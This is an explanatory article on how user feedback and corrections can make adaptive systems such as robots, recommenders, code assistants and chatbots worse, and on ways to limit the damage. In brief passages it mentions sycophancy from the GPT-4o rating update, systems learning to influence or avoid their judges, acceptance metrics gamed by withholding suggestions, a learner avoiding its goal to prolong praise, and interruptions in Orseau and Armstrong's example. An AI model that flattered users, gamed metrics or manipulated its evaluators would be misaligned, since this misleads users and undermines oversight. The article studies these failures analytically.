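# How user feedback can make learning systems worse, and how to limit the damage

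## How a system learns from its users, and what can go wrong

An adaptive system changes its behaviour in response to feedback it receives in use. Recommender systems, code assistants, chatbots and household robots can all work this way. Users may give feedback when they click a thumbs-up, edit an output, move a robot's arm or just stop reading. Feedback usually makes the system more useful, but it can also make it worse in several ways that call for different remedies.

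*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistive robot that serves a care recipient and a caregiver whose preferences conflict. Suppose such a robot has one adjustable setting, the distance at which it stops in front of a person, and that it starts at 100 centimetres. The care recipient, who is hard of hearing, pulls it in to 60. The robot treats the pull as a signal about where it should have stopped and moves its setting halfway, to 80. An hour later the caregiver finds 80 too close and pushes the robot back to 120. The robot again moves its setting halfway, so after learning from both people it is back at 100, which neither of them asked for.

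Learning from users is a loop in which the system acts, a user reacts, software turns the reaction into a training signal, the system updates, and the next user meets the changed system. The system also influences its users. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014), an early overview of systems that learn interactively, describes students who taught a program called Wekinator to turn their gestures into musical sounds. Some of the students changed their goals to fit what the program could learn.

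### The basic update

The robot's arithmetic is the simplest version of a rule that runs through the whole subject:

new setting = old setting + learning rate × (feedback − old setting)

The learning rate, here 0.5, is the fraction of the gap between current behaviour and the latest feedback that one update closes. At 0 the robot ignores all feedback, and at 1 its behaviour matches the feedback from the last person who touched it.

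The right rate depends on how informative the feedback is. Feedback is calibrated when the system weights it in proportion to the information it carries about the right behaviour. A deliberate pull from the person the robot is serving carries a good deal more information than a knock from a passing trolley, which carries almost none, so a robot that gives both a weight of 0.5 is badly calibrated. The weight can be calculated exactly in the easy case where the best distance never changes and the corrections scatter around it with independent errors of similar size. The tenth correction should then close a tenth of the gap and the hundredth a hundredth, which makes the setting the average of all the corrections so far. This schedule fails if the best distance drifts, because the weights shrink towards zero and the robot stops keeping up with the drift.

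### Kinds of feedback

A rating indicates only how good or bad an output was. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses ratings from 1 to 10, as well as comparisons, in which a person chooses the better of two pieces of behaviour. Unlike ratings and comparisons, a correction shows the system what it should have done. It can be an edit, a takeover, a nudge or a sentence.

An intervention is a correction made while the system is still acting. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes interventions from other corrections by whether developers can later see what the system would have done uncorrected. They can compare an edited draft with the original, but when a driver grabs the wheel of a self-driving car, they can only estimate what the car would have done next.

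All of these signals are explicit. Implicit signals are things people do for their own reasons, such as accepting a suggestion, leaving a chat, or rephrasing a question. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses follow-up messages like these rephrased questions for training. Implicit feedback is plentiful and takes no extra effort from the user, but the user did not mean it as a message. Someone who leaves a chat may have found the answer or given up.

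People also ignore the categories. Amershi and colleagues describe an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which volunteers trained a simulated cook by rewarding it for what it had just done. The instructions ruled out telling the cook what to do next, but volunteers did so anyway, by rewarding an empty bowl that they wanted the cook to pick up. Ratings are also skewed, because people give more praise than blame. Knox and Stone found that this can lead a learner that adds up reward over the long run to avoid the goal its teacher has in mind, if reaching the goal ends the session and therefore the praise.

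### Whose behaviour changes, and where the change sits

The two people in the example would not have disagreed if the robot had kept a separate distance for each of them. Most research on personal robots does adapt the robot to a single user, as Civit and colleagues point out, but a robot that learns from only one person learns slowly. A shared model is one model that serves many users. It learns from everyone's feedback, including their mistakes, so one user's feedback can change what others receive.

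A second distinction is where the system stores what it has learned. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. A change to the weights can affect any later answer and is hard to identify or undo. Stored memory is a set of notes that the system reads before it responds, such as "this user likes short answers". A person can read and delete a note, and it usually affects only one user.

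### From judgements to training

A stopping distance is a single number. A chatbot's answer is not, and users seldom write out the answer they wanted, so developers commonly put a second model in between. A reward model learns from human judgements to score outputs, and its scores then serve to train the system. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe. A judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links such choices to scores:

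probability that a judge prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities fit the choices people actually made. For each comparison it minimises

loss = −log(probability of the choice the judge made)

which is large when the reward model confidently favoured the answer that the judge turned down. Only differences between scores matter, so a high score has no absolute meaning. Nor does winning a comparison make an answer correct. As Lambert notes, both answers may be wrong, and the judge has picked the less bad one.

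The next stage trains the system against the reward. The system produces answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. In symbols, training maximises the average of r(x, y), the score of answer y to prompt x. Taken alone, this goal favours any output that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, a training cost that grows as the system's output probabilities move away from those of a reference version, normally the model as it stood before this stage:

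goal = average reward − β × KL(system, reference)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the system's own outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under the system to its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two behave identically. The number β sets how heavily the system is penalized for moving away from the reference.

The choice of β has a large effect. Lambert shows that the best solution to this trade-off multiplies each output's reference probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. If one answer scores a point above a rival, its probability relative to the rival's therefore grows by a factor of e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A lower β means more optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training pushes the system towards outputs with high reward. This pressure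 is the same whether the answer deserved its one-point lead or got it from a careless judge. The penalty limits how far the system moves, whether or not the move is an improvement.

### Live learning in 2026

Several kinds of product now routinely learn from their users. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent's code-completion tool, CodeBuddy, learns from edits. More than 10,000 developers at Tencent Cloud use it each day, with an average of 273 completion requests each. When the tool makes a request, software records the code just before and just after the cursor, then tracks changes to the code between them. Once the developer moves on, whatever code is there becomes the target that the tool should have suggested. A second language model trims the target to the length of one suggestion, and automatic checks remove broken code, malicious patterns and stray passwords.

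Over five months of refining this process, the share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, while the share of all code that the tool wrote rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. A tool can raise its acceptance rate by making no suggestion when it is likely to be wrong, so such production measures can be gamed, contrary to what Dong and colleagues believe. Their training data included cases where the correct output was no suggestion. Withholding bad suggestions may well help developers, but it is not the same as writing better code.

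Other products also learn from their users. The code editor Cursor ships new versions of its Composer agent as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues). *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes health apps that use a person's heart rate or reported stress to decide whether to send a notification, then adjust based on the response. Such an app gets few chances with each person, and someone it annoys may delete it.

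Not every AI system learns continuously. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that companies confine live learning to a narrow component of a larger system. At Meta, for instance, the learner tunes the parameters of an existing bidding controller, and only the tuned controller goes into service. Large language models mostly remain a "static artifact" between releases, as *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) puts it. They still learn from users, but more slowly, when developers use feedback to train an update. User ratings fed into the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days because the model had begun to flatter people.

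### The case for learning after release

In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) make the fullest argument for going further. They contend that deployed reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) should never stop. Freezing a system at release makes sense if its designers have already found the best behaviour, as they have for checkers, which a program has solved completely. Elsewhere, conditions change after release, sometimes because of the system's own actions, as when a recommender shifts its users' tastes, and sometimes for outside reasons. Goals are also revised, and situations arise that training never covered. A frozen system then performs worse until someone notices and retrains it. In a simulation of a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts, the frozen controller eventually failed, while one that kept learning maintained its performance.

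Users also know things that designers do not. A developer who corrects a suggestion adds house conventions, business rules and constraints that appear in no public code, and she has reason to get them right because she is responsible for the result. A shared model can pass on what she adds to help strangers, as its designers hope. Tencent trained a model on its own developers' edits and gave it to outside customers, whose acceptance rate was 37.55%, compared with 25.01% for the version trained without those edits.

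Behdin and colleagues address the objection that engineers can thoroughly test a fixed system before release, but not one that keeps changing. They reply that a fixed system also becomes unsafe as conditions change, and that retraining by hand has its own risks. They recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback version. They establish that leaving a system unchanged is risky, but not whether live learning is less risky in any particular product, which depends heavily on the quality of the feedback.

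They concede that their argument covers only systems with a reward signal that exists and can be trusted. Yet their examples of reliable feedback include click-through rates, revenue and accepted suggestions. A click reliably shows that somebody clicked, but whether it shows that the system did well depends on what "well" means.

### Worse by what measure

One standard is the user's considered interests, meaning what they would endorse on reflection rather than what they choose in the moment. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites work by Anwar and Hardt showing that a recommender can exploit the gap between the two by steering people towards options that hold their attention but leave them dissatisfied. The paper itself measures regret, defined as what the user lost by following the recommendation. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and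 Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults arranged news feeds for imagined readers according to those readers' stated values. The participants' comments suggested that engagement measures survive because they suit platforms, not because they reflect what users value. These comments are opinions about the platforms rather than measurements of them, but they come from the people whose clicks supply the signal.

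A second standard is accuracy on the task. What the user accepts may not be accurate, even when the user is an expert. Dong and colleagues warn that a developer's final edit may be a temporary "compromise", a quick hack to get the program running, and a tool that learns from that edit learns to repeat the hack.

The third standard is the interests of other users, which conflicted in the care robot example. Civit and colleagues would have the robot treat each person's preference as an argument with a starting strength between 0 and 1, let the reasons on either side support or attack one another, and act on the preference that ends up strongest. This makes the reasons visible, but the result still depends on the starting strengths, which somebody has to choose. A change that brings the robot closer for one person brings it too close for the other, so anyone who claims that feedback has made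 a system worse needs to specify by which standard and for whom.

Feedback can do its damage by six main routes:

- A user corrects behaviour that was right, and the system follows.
- The user's correction is sound, but the system draws the wrong lesson from it or applies the lesson too widely.
- Feedback rewards something other than good work, such as agreement with the user, and training amplifies it.
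- The system learns to influence the people who judge it, or to avoid situations in which they would judge it badly.
- A wrong correction stays in the conversation or in stored memory and distorts later answers, although no weight has changed.
- A handful of users, or one person behind many false accounts, shift a model that everyone else shares.

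## Mistaken corrections and how fast the system follows them

A user can know exactly what she wants and still correct a system imprecisely. Suppose the care recipient from the earlier example lives alone with her robot, and 60 centimetres is the best stopping distance for her. Her pulls might end at 52, 67 and 61 centimetres. If the robot already stops at 60, each of these corrections makes it a little worse, and the learning rate determines how much.

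### The cost of chasing noise

Write g for the learning rate and measure all distances from the best one, so that a perfect setting is 0. Each correction then consists only of a random error, e. Assume that the errors are independent, average zero and have variance σ², which is the average squared error. Its square root, σ, is the typical size of an error. The basic update becomes

new setting = (1 − g) × old setting + g × e

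The setting never comes to rest, because every correction brings a new error, but after a while the amount of wandering becomes steady. Let V be the variance of the setting at that point. Variances of independent quantities add, after multiplying each by the square of its coefficient, so

V = (1 − g)²V + g²σ²

Collecting the terms in V gives g(2 − g)V = g²σ², and therefore

V = gσ² / (2 − g)

If the user's pulls are typically off by 10 centimetres, a robot that follows each one in full (g = 1) will also typically be off by 10 centimetres. At g = 0.5 its typical error falls to 5.8 centimetres, and at g = 0.1 it falls to 2.3.

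Randomness in the machine does the same damage. Suppose the user judges distances perfectly, but the robot's wheels slip, so that it stops a random distance from where its setting would put it. She corrects each miss accurately, and the robot shifts its setting to make up for a slip that will not recur. What she sees next time is the wandering of the setting plus a fresh slip:

total variance = gσ² / (2 − g) + σ² = 2σ² / (2 − g)

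At g = 1 this comes to 2σ², twice the variance she would have seen if the robot had ignored her. Kosut, deRoover and colleagues derive both formulas in *Run-to-Run Control of Static Systems* for factories where engineers adjust the recipe for each production run based on the errors in the last one. They also show that the process is stable only if g is between 0 and 2. Above 1 each adjustment overshoots, and from 2 upwards the swings do not die out. An engineer who aims for g = 1 can reach 2 if her adjustments have twice the effect she expected.

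W. Edwards Deming, a statistician and well-known teacher of quality management, used the case g = 1 as a classroom demonstration. Someone drops a marble through a funnel aimed at a target, and the marble comes to rest a random distance away. The operator can leave the funnel where it is or, after each drop, move it from its current position by the size of the last miss in the opposite direction, which feels conscientious. *The Funnel Experiment* (Reshef) reproduces Deming's results for 15 drops. The average squared miss works out at 7.6 with the funnel left alone and 20.7 with the compensation. Over a long run, compensating would double the average squared miss. The increase was larger in this short series because consecutive misses often happened to fall on opposite sides.

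*Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited* (Olsen, 2007) reports that Deming said he wanted to show the "unbelievable losses" from over-adjustment, and that he credited the idea to a colleague, Lloyd Nelson. The demonstration includes two more ways to move the funnel, and both are unstable. If the operator measures her compensation from the target instead of from the funnel's current position, the marble lands on one side of the target and then the other, at growing distances. A robot would do this if it applied each correction to its factory setting and discarded its earlier adjustments. If she places the funnel over the spot where the last marble landed, the marble drifts away from the target, and any return is temporary. A robot would do this if it assumed that its user wants it wherever it last stopped.

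The urge to compensate is common. Olsen runs a version of the experiment with a toy dart gun. When the first dart lands to the right, some students always tell the shooter to aim left. The Deming Institute gives the example of changing a company's policy after the latest staff survey, and Reshef gives the example of reacting to a single customer's complaint. A team that retrains a chatbot whenever a few users complain about one kind of answer runs the same risk.

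Deming's conclusion that adjusting a stable process makes it worse depends on the process already being on target. Kosut and colleagues give a case where the setting starts two standard deviations (2σ) off. Left alone, the process misses by about 2.2σ (the square root of the average squared miss). Correcting each miss in full reduces this to 1.4σ, and correcting half of it reduces this to 1.15σ. Full correction beats doing nothing whenever the setting is off by more than σ. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objects that the experiment's conditions seldom hold in industries that run continuous processes, where active control has worked very well for decades.

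### What drift adds

One reason for active control is that the best setting may move. The care recipient's hearing may be getting worse, so that she needs the robot slightly closer each month. Let the best distance shift by δ between one correction and the next. The setting then trails behind it. At each step the drift widens the average gap by δ and the correction closes a fraction g of it, so the gap stops growing when g × gap = δ. The steady lag is therefore δ/g. Its square adds to the variance from noise:

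excess squared error = gσ² / (2 − g) + δ² / g²

Here are the results for σ = 1 and δ = 0.1, so the drift in one step is a tenth of the typical error in a correction.

| Learning rate g | Error from noise | Error from lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

A robot that obeys every correction in full does about as badly as one that barely responds. The total is lowest where the formula's slope is zero, which happens when g³ = (δ/σ)²(2 − g)². Here that gives g ≈ 0.31. The best rate would be about 0.2 if the user's corrections were twice as noisy, or about 0.07 if the drift were instead ten times slower.

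A low learning rate is therefore not always the cautious choice. Kosut and colleagues simulated a machine that grows a thin oxide film on silicon wafers. They adjusted five temperatures after each run to bring the film to the right thickness at 21 points. The film reached its final accuracy after two runs with g = 1, and after about thirty with g = 0.1. A factory can wait for thirty runs, but somebody training a household robot would probably give up long before the thirtieth correction, or conclude that the robot was not responding and start to exaggerate their corrections.

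### Trusting a rating too much

A thumbs-up has no size, so a system cannot move a fraction of the way towards it. The designer has to decide how much evidence it provides. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, give a formula for a learner whose teacher marks its actions "right" or "wrong". Let C be the teacher's reliability, the probability that any one label is correct, and suppose that before any labels arrive an action is as likely to be right as wrong. A right action earns an approval with probability C, and a wrong action earns one with probability 1 − C. Each approval therefore multiplies the odds that the action is right by C/(1 − C), and each disapproval divides them by the same amount. If Δ is the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals, then

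probability that the action is right = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Suppose an action has two more approvals than disapprovals. If the designer assumes the teacher is correct 90% of the time, the odds that the action is right are 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, and the formula gives a probability of 99%. If the teacher is correct only 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, and the probability should be only 69%. The system would act as if one such conclusion in a hundred were wrong, when nearly one in three is. This teacher would have to give eleven net approvals to justify the confidence that the system had after two.

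Griffith and colleagues tested the method with a simulated teacher in small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, varying how often the teacher gave labels and how often the labels were correct. They compared the method with older ones that turn each label into a numerical reward. One of these gave each approval a fixed weight when the learner chose its next move. In Pac-Man, a very large weight helped when 80% of labels were correct, but when 55% were correct, it made the learner do far worse than a learner with no teacher. The new method stayed close to or above the no-teacher level throughout, but it had an advantage because the researchers gave it the teacher's true reliability.

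Griffith and colleagues also tested wrong estimates of the teacher's reliability. When the true reliability was 0.8, assuming 0.55 removed almost all the benefit of the teacher, while assuming 1.0 made the learner improve faster than assuming the correct value did. This is evidence against worrying too much about overestimates, though they warn that an overestimate can lock in poor behaviour, especially if labels are rare. Overtrusting the simulated teacher was also fairly safe, because it knew the right answer and its errors were independent, so later labels tended to outweigh earlier mistakes. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports that Cederborg and colleagues later validated the method with human trainers.

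Human errors are often not independent. A user with a misconception will press thumbs-down every time she sees the answer she wrongly believes is false, and the formula counts each press as new evidence. At C = 0.6, five presses from the same person produce 88% confidence, although the system has received only one opinion. Designers can try to estimate each user's reliability from past feedback, but they also need to know whether the user repeats the same errors.

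Lowering the learning rate delays the effect of a repeated error but doesn't prevent it. If the care recipient always pulls the robot to 50 centimetres when 60 would serve her better, its setting will converge on 50 whatever the value of g. It therefore matters a good deal whether real users' mistakes scatter around the right answer or lean in one direction. The best evidence on this comes from studies that let people edit a learning system directly.

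### What happens when people edit a learner

Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues built a news site called YourNews (*Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems*, 2007). For each topic, the site built a profile from the 100 most heavily weighted words in the articles a reader had opened, and it ranked new articles by their similarity to that profile. In one version, readers could see the profile, add words, remove words with a click and watch the ranking change immediately. The comparison version made the same kind of recommendations but hid the profile.

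Ten graduate students acted as information analysts. They collected articles for one report on school shootings and another on food contamination, using the editable version for one topic and the comparison version for the other. The researchers judged the relevance of 456 articles by hand. They measured precision, the share of articles in a report that were relevant, and recall, here the share of the topic's main events that the report covered.

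Editing made the reports worse. Precision was 0.87 without editing and 0.75 with it. Recall fell from 0.75 to 0.60 on food contamination and from 0.78 to 0.71 on the shootings. The table shows how each student edited the profile and what share of the site's top 20 recommendations was relevant afterward.

| Topic | Student | Words added | Words removed | Relevant share of top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
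| Food contamination | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0.750 |
| Food contamination | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.673 |
| Food contamination | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.610 |
| Food contamination | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.607 |
| Food contamination | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.516 |
| School shootings | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| School shootings | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.943 |
| School shootings | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.900 |
| School shootings | 9 | 3 | 4 | 0.838 |
| School shootings | 5 | 1 | 15 | 0.304 |

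Students who edited more tended to get worse recommendations. On the shootings, the number of edits accounts for 94% of the variation between students, but that figure comes from a line fitted to only five students, one of whom removed 15 words. On food contamination, the number of edits accounts for only 16%. Removing words seems to have done more harm than adding them. Ahn and colleagues estimate that it did about four times as much harm, but they chose that ratio because it best fitted these same ten students, so it is weak evidence.

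It is also unclear whether editing led to poor recommendations or the reverse, since a student who sees poor recommendations has more reason to edit. The comparison between the two versions is less affected by this problem, because the researchers assigned students to versions at random. Students 3 and 5, who had the worst results in their groups, also did well enough when they could not edit, with scores of 0.95 and 0.79.

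The students did not seem to notice the harm. Their average satisfaction was 3.9 out of 5 with the editable version and 3.4 with the other, and they felt somewhat more in control with the editable one, but neither difference was statistically significant. They were equally confident that each version could find useful news, at 3.75. Ahn and colleagues had expected people to learn from instant results which edits worked, and suspect this failed because the students could not tell good recommendations from bad ones. The students' enthusiasm for adding words did drop, from 4.1 in the first session to 2.9 in the second.

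Some of the edits may have been more sensible than the scores suggest. YourNews often put stories at the top that the students had already read elsewhere, and striking out a word was one way to push those stories down. Doing so lowers a relevance score even if the reader is better off without a fifth article about the same shooting. But this does not easily explain why the finished reports covered fewer events. In *NewsMe*, Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky (2007) studied another news site with an editable profile and also advised caution.

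### Why sensible edits go wrong

Two larger experiments point to a mechanism. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) asked people to improve a program by choosing which words it should use to sort film reviews into positive and negative.

Their first experiment examined how people decide. A hundred online workers each judged 56 words. With each word they saw ten short extracts from reviews and two scores, which supposedly estimated how well the program would do with and without the word. The researchers made up the scores so they could pair emotional words with discouraging scores and neutral words with encouraging ones. "Amazing", for instance, appeared to cut the program's score from 94 to 52. Both the word's emotional strength and the scores affected the workers' choices, but emotional strength counted about three times as much. The workers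 also took longer to decide when the two conflicted.

In the second experiment, the researchers gave 25 people with some training in machine learning a real program that had learned from 400 reviews. For each of 56 words, participants saw the program's F1 scores with and without that word, measured on 100 other reviews. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. When participants rejected a word, the program retrained before showing them the next one.

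Average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the 100 reviews that produced the scores on screen, but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on 2,500 reviews that the participants never saw. The fall is small enough to be chance, so the experiment does not establish that the edits did harm, but it does show that the improvement on screen did not carry over to the other reviews. The participants had spent about 17 minutes editing, and even those who ended up with a better program saw its performance rise and fall along the way.

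Statisticians call this overfitting, adjusting a model to the accidents of a particular set of examples. With only 100 reviews, much of the apparent effect of removing a word is luck. Someone who makes 56 decisions in a row, checking the latest score each time, accumulates lucky results and mistakes them for progress. She is compensating for noise, like the operator of Deming's funnel. The participants said they paid little attention to the scores, rating their importance at 2 out of 5, but their choices did follow the scores to some extent.

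Wu and colleagues ran 97,200 simulations to test whether the participants had stopped too early or chosen badly. The simulations covered three ways of judging a word, three editing strategies, three collections of text, three learning algorithms and a range of other settings. Each simulated user kept editing until it had rejected 1,000 proposed changes in a row. None of the ways of judging words reliably improved the program, including the one that the researchers had fitted to the real participants. Edits helped slightly on average when the program had 500 examples to work with, but did harm when it had 5,000.

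Wu and colleagues stress that they studied one narrow kind of editing on one kind of task. Their programs were also much simpler than a modern language model, in which no user can switch off a single word. The more general lesson is that a user fixes the case in front of her, but the fix also applies to thousands of cases she has not seen.

A second problem arises even if the user reasons perfectly. Many systems show people what they have learned so far and ask for comments. The comments then contain some of the system's own evidence, and a system that treats them as independent counts that evidence twice. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, call this double use of data.

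Suppose that a system estimates an 80% chance that the word "sturdy" helps to predict a product's star rating. It shows the figure to a user, who knows something about kitchenware and raises it to 90%. In terms of odds, she has gone from 4 to 1 up to 9 to 1, so her own knowledge is worth a factor of 9/4 = 2.25. A naive system takes her 90% as new evidence worth a factor of 9 and multiplies it by the 4 it already had. It ends up with 36 to 1, or 97%, which is higher than either of them had reason to go. If she had no view of her own and merely endorsed the 80%, the naive system would still have become more confident, at 94%. The remedy that Daee and colleagues propose is to divide out what the system has shown:

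evidence from the user = odds the user states / odds the system showed

They tested it on Amazon reviews of kitchen products. The program learned from 500 reviews and then predicted the star ratings of 4,649 others. Participants used sliders to rate how relevant each of 70 words was to the prediction, and 45 of the 48 gave usable answers. The sliders started at zero for 23 of these people and at the program's own estimates for the other 22, whose answers leaned towards those estimates. For example, they rated the relevance of "heavy" at 0.36 on average, while the group that had not seen the program's estimate of 0.20 rated it at 0.52.

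Without any feedback, the program's average squared error was 1.835. Feedback from people who had seen the estimates reduced it to 1.744, and dividing out those estimates reduced it to 1.705. This correction improved the result for all 22 people. Double counting therefore lost about 30% of the possible gain, but the program was still more accurate with uncorrected feedback than with none.

### When user control helps

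Daee and colleagues' result is evidence for letting users influence the system, and other studies also support this. Ahn and colleagues cite an experiment by Koenemann and Belkin in which a document search system suggested extra terms. People performed 15% better when they could see and change those terms, and they needed fewer attempts to reach a good query. Wu and colleagues describe work by Kulesza and others on "explanatory debugging", in which a program explains its predictions word by word and the user responds by adding, removing or reweighting words. Accuracy generally rose as participants gave more feedback, and the explanations helped them understand how the program worked. However, Kulesza's group also noticed that this kind of feedback does not always produce the most accurate program.

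The explanations may account for part of the difference, since participants in Wu and colleagues' experiments saw only scores and extracts. But the studies also differ in how much information the learner had before it received any feedback. A search begins with a few words typed by the user. Raghavan and colleagues, whose work Wu and colleagues review, found that choosing words by hand helps when the program has at most 50 labelled documents. Daee and colleagues' program had fewer reviews than words to learn about. Anyone who has read a few product reviews would know that "recommend" is relevant, but the program put its relevance at only 0.16, while people who had not seen that estimate put it at 0.84.

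Studies of news filtering fit the same pattern. In a 2004 experiment that Ahn and colleagues cite, Annika Waern found that users' edits can improve bad profiles but typically harm good ones. Rudström and Waern (2005) found in *Can readers understand their profiles?* that a profile written by the user at the outset improved filtering, and that the benefit lasted after the system had learned from feedback. Editing a profile that the system had already learned did not improve filtering.

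Some arithmetic shows why this should happen. Suppose that the system's current setting has an error with variance v, and that the user's correction has an independent error with variance u. The best compromise moves the setting towards the correction by the fraction

weight = v / (v + u)

If a user's pulls are typically off by 10 centimetres, a new robot that is typically off by 20 should move 400/(400 + 100) = 80% of the way to wherever she pulls it. After a few weeks of learning, when the robot is typically off by only 5 and the user is as accurate as before, it should move 25/(25 + 100) = 20% of the way. A robot that treats each pull as a command moves all the way in both cases, so its typical error becomes 10 centimetres, which is half the new robot's error but double the experienced one's.

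YourNews and the film-review program both treated edits as commands. When a user deleted a word, the system stopped using it, however much evidence it had that the word was useful. Wu and colleagues suggest that systems should treat such edits as uncertain observations, and that people's time would be better spent checking the training data or examining patterns of error. They also recommend testing changes on data that the user has not seen. Tencent's code-completion tool, which improved by learning from developers' edits, is closer to this approach. Its users correct individual suggestions, not the model itself, and each edit is one example among a great many.

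The weight v/(v + u) is hard to estimate in a product because nobody knows the size of the system's current error. Asking users does not solve this. Rudström and Waern found no correlation between how highly people rated a profile and how well it filtered the news, so the people most inclined to edit their profiles are not necessarily the ones whose profiles need editing.

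## Corrections the system misreads

A user can correct a system accurately and for a good reason, and the system can still learn the wrong lesson. The correction shows what should have happened in one case, but the system has to infer why, and it can only infer reasons it can represent.

### A push the robot cannot explain

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that comes too close to a person while carrying a cup to a table, so she pushes it away. The robot measures its distance from the table but not from people. Her push also happens to lower the arm slightly, so the robot learns to carry cups closer to the table.

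The mistake follows from the way such robots learn. The robot scores each possible path on a few features, such as its height above the table added up along the way. It multiplies each feature by a weight, which represents how much the person minds it, and takes the path with the lowest total. When someone pushes the arm, the software bends the planned path in the direction of the push, treats the result as the path the person wanted, and updates each weight:

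new weight = old weight − α × (feature on the corrected path − feature on the planned path)

α sets the size of the step. Suppose it is 0.5, the weight on height starts at 0.2, and the push lowers the height feature from 3.0 to 2.6. The new weight is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, so the robot now puts twice as much weight on staying low. The person only meant to push the robot sideways, but that part of the push has no effect because no feature measures it.

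Some robots keep a probability for every possible set of weights instead of a single best guess. Bobu and colleagues point out that this doesn't solve the problem. Such a robot still assumes that one of its hypotheses is correct, so a push that none of them can explain shifts probability from one wrong hypothesis to another.

Their remedy uses the fact that people tend not to waste effort. Someone who wants the arm lower will push it straight down. The robot therefore compares the actual push, u, with the gentlest push, u\*, that would have changed its known features by the same amount:

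β = k / (2 × (|u|² − |u\*|²))

The constant k is the number of separate forces, one for each joint of the arm. A high β means the push was an efficient way to change something the robot knows about. If the person pushes mostly sideways with a strength of 10, when a downward push of 2 would have lowered the arm just as much, the difference between the squares is 96. If she pushes almost straight down with a strength of 5, when 4.8 would have been enough, the difference is only 1.96 and β is about 49 times as high.

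The robot then converts β into a probability. To calibrate this step, the researchers collected pushes from people whom they had told what to correct, so they knew which pushes the robot's features could explain. The update becomes

new weight = old weight − α × p × (change in the feature)

where p is the probability that the robot's features explain the push. (In the full method p also depends on the new weights, so the robot has to solve for them numerically.) With p = 0.1, the weight in the example rises from 0.2 to 0.22 instead of 0.4. This is calibrated feedback in the sense used earlier, except that the doubt concerns the robot's understanding and not the user's reliability.

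Bobu and colleagues tested the idea on a seven-jointed robot arm. In a first experiment, 12 people each pushed the arm once during a run, and β was significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature they were correcting. Pushes meant to correct a feature missing from the model still changed the features in it, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned something false.

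In a second experiment, 12 people taught the arm to carry a cup lower or to hold it upright. The robot's model included the relevant feature in two of the four tasks. Each person tried both update rules without knowing how either worked. The researchers measured how far the features of the robot's path were from those of the ideal path. When the relevant feature was missing, the confidence-weighted rule brought the robot's path significantly closer to the ideal (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, the two rules did about equally well (p = 0.9991).

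Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new rule. They did not find the robot any better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted, which is unsurprising because the rule only keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing. The test was fairly easy, since the researchers showed everyone the desired path beforehand and 10 of the 12 participants had a technical background.

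A follow-up study in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) found a more serious weakness. Another 12 people guided the arm by hand to keep the cup away from their bodies, and the robot again had no feature for this. From one starting position, the method worked, and the robot had low confidence in every explanation. From another, some paths that avoided the person also avoided a laptop, which the robot did have a feature for. From such a path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop.

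The opposite error also occurred. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most of them lowered it gradually. The best path under the robot's formula drops to table height at once and stays there, so these sensible demonstrations looked careless. The robot identified the right feature only after pooling all 12 demonstrations. Low confidence can mean that a feature is missing or that the robot's model of how people move is wrong, and the method cannot distinguish between the two.

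Bobu and colleagues call the laptop problem fundamental. The more explanations a system can represent, the more likely one of them is to fit a correction by accident, and only many varied corrections will show that it is wrong. It is therefore doubtful that the method would carry over directly to a large language model, which can represent a plausible reason for almost any correction.

### Interruptions that change the lesson

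An interruption causes a different kind of misreading, because it changes the results the system learns from. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that can either sort boxes in a warehouse or go outside to fetch one. Sorting earns a reward of 6 and fetching a box earns 10 (both are ten times the paper's figures). Half the time it rains, and an operator cuts the trip short, so the robot earns 0. The operator still wants the robot to fetch boxes on dry days, but whether it will do so depends on how it learns.

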